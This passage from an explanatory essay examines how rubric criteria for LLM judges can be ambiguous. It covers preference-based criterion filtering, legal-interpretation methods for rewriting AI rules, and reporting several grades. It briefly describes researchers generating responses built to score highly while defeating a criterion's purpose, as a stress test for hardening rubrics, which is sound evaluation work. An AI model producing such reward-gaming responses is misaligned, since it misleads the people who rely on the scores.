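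*From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly rewards agreement between judges when choosing how to split a criterion, but it also considers how well the new criteria separate good responses from bad ones. Neither safeguard identifies the value the writer had in mind.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests each criterion against human preferences instead. It takes pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one, has a judge score both on each criterion, and keeps the criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher. Length, for example, may distinguish many pairs, but it is dropped as a criterion if people prefer the longer response only half the time. This selection raised the judges' accuracy at predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%.

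Their other repair rewords criteria that a bad response can satisfy. One model writes responses designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose, and another checks whether they do. An editor then proposes changes, such as a limit on the score or a list of things not to reward. Roy and colleagues accept a change only if it lets fewer bad responses through without lowering agreement between judges too much. The share of attacks that earned a high score fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges, measured by alpha, barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, so it would have given almost no sign that the rubric had improved.

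A rubric writer could choose between readings of a criterion by testing which version better predicts people's preferences. That would show how those people read the criterion, which isn't necessarily how its original writer meant it. If the original writer is still available, they can say which reading they meant.

### Methods borrowed from law

When people read a law differently, legislatures can amend it, and courts can follow agreed principles for interpreting it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. An LLM judge decided whether chatbot responses complied with each rule.

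To rewrite a rule, the researchers had one judge apply it in 12 ways based on legal principles of interpretation, such as keeping strictly to the wording or following the rule's purpose. A second model proposed new wordings, and they kept the one that produced the least disagreement among the 12 interpretations. In another version, they trained the second model to reduce disagreement while changing as little of the text as possible.

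They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 1 bit if the interpretations split evenly and 0 if they all agree. If one of the 12 dissents, it is 0.41 bits. These are averages over 5,000 real conversations for the five rules with the most disagreement:

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
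| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The revised torture rule shows how a rewrite can end disagreement by changing what the rule requires. The original required opposing torture, which is a stronger duty than the revised rule's requirement not to support it. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the revised one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions still saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting for consistency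 doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent.

The other approach was to leave the rules unchanged and tell five judge models which principle of interpretation to use. Without this guidance, 20 of the 56 rules had at least one dissenting judge in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest without guidance, compared with the other conditions tested.

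No single principle worked for every rule. Most of the 12 principles reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. But for a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 created more disagreement than they removed.

Principles like these can't supply most missing values. A judge who reads "a recent 20% improvement in speed" literally still doesn't know which version to use as the baseline, and one who follows the criterion's purpose needs to know why the team is measuring speed. A rubric could instead include defaults, such as "percentages are relative to the starting value unless a criterion states otherwise". Each default would fill many similar gaps, provided it suits every criterion it covers.

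### When to give more than one grade

A single reading is best if the writer had one value in mind and can still say what it was. It may also be unavoidable, as when a training algorithm needs one reward. In other cases, evaluators can keep several readings and report a grade for each:

- Readers need different baselines. A customer upgrading from version 1 wants to know how much faster version 3 is than version 1, while the developers of version 3 may care more about whether it is slower than version 2.
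- The writer is unavailable, and nothing in the instructions or earlier grades shows what the criterion meant.
- The writer left the choice open on purpose. As He and colleagues note, people who make rules sometimes value ambiguity.

For the file converter, the report could state that it is 19% faster than version 1 and 5% slower than version 2. Averaging the two verdicts would give the converter half a mark, which is wrong whichever version is the baseline.

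The number of grades grows quickly, since four missing values with two options each give 16 combinations. Evaluators can report fewer grades by fixing the values that nobody disputes, such as the unit, and grading separately only for the rest. They also need to apply the same values to every system they compare. Otherwise one system may look better only because its developer chose a more favourable baseline.

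The lowest and highest possible scores may be enough to show whether an unstated baseline affects the result of a whole rubric. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and an answer passes seven and fails two on every reading, but passes or fails the last depending on the baseline. Its score is either 70% or 80%. If the pass mark is 60%, the answer passes with either score, but if it is 75%, someone has to choose the baseline before the answer can pass or fail.

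Some grading tools let a judge decline to grade a criterion. *Autorubric* has a "cannot assess" verdict intended for work that lacks the necessary information, and a judge could also use it when the criterion itself has a gap. But the evaluator has to decide how to count that verdict. In the example, the answer scores 78% (7 of 9) if the evaluator leaves the criterion out, 70% if they count it as a fail, and 75% if they give it half a mark. With a pass mark of 75%, the answer could still pass or fail depending on a rule that the rubric may not state.
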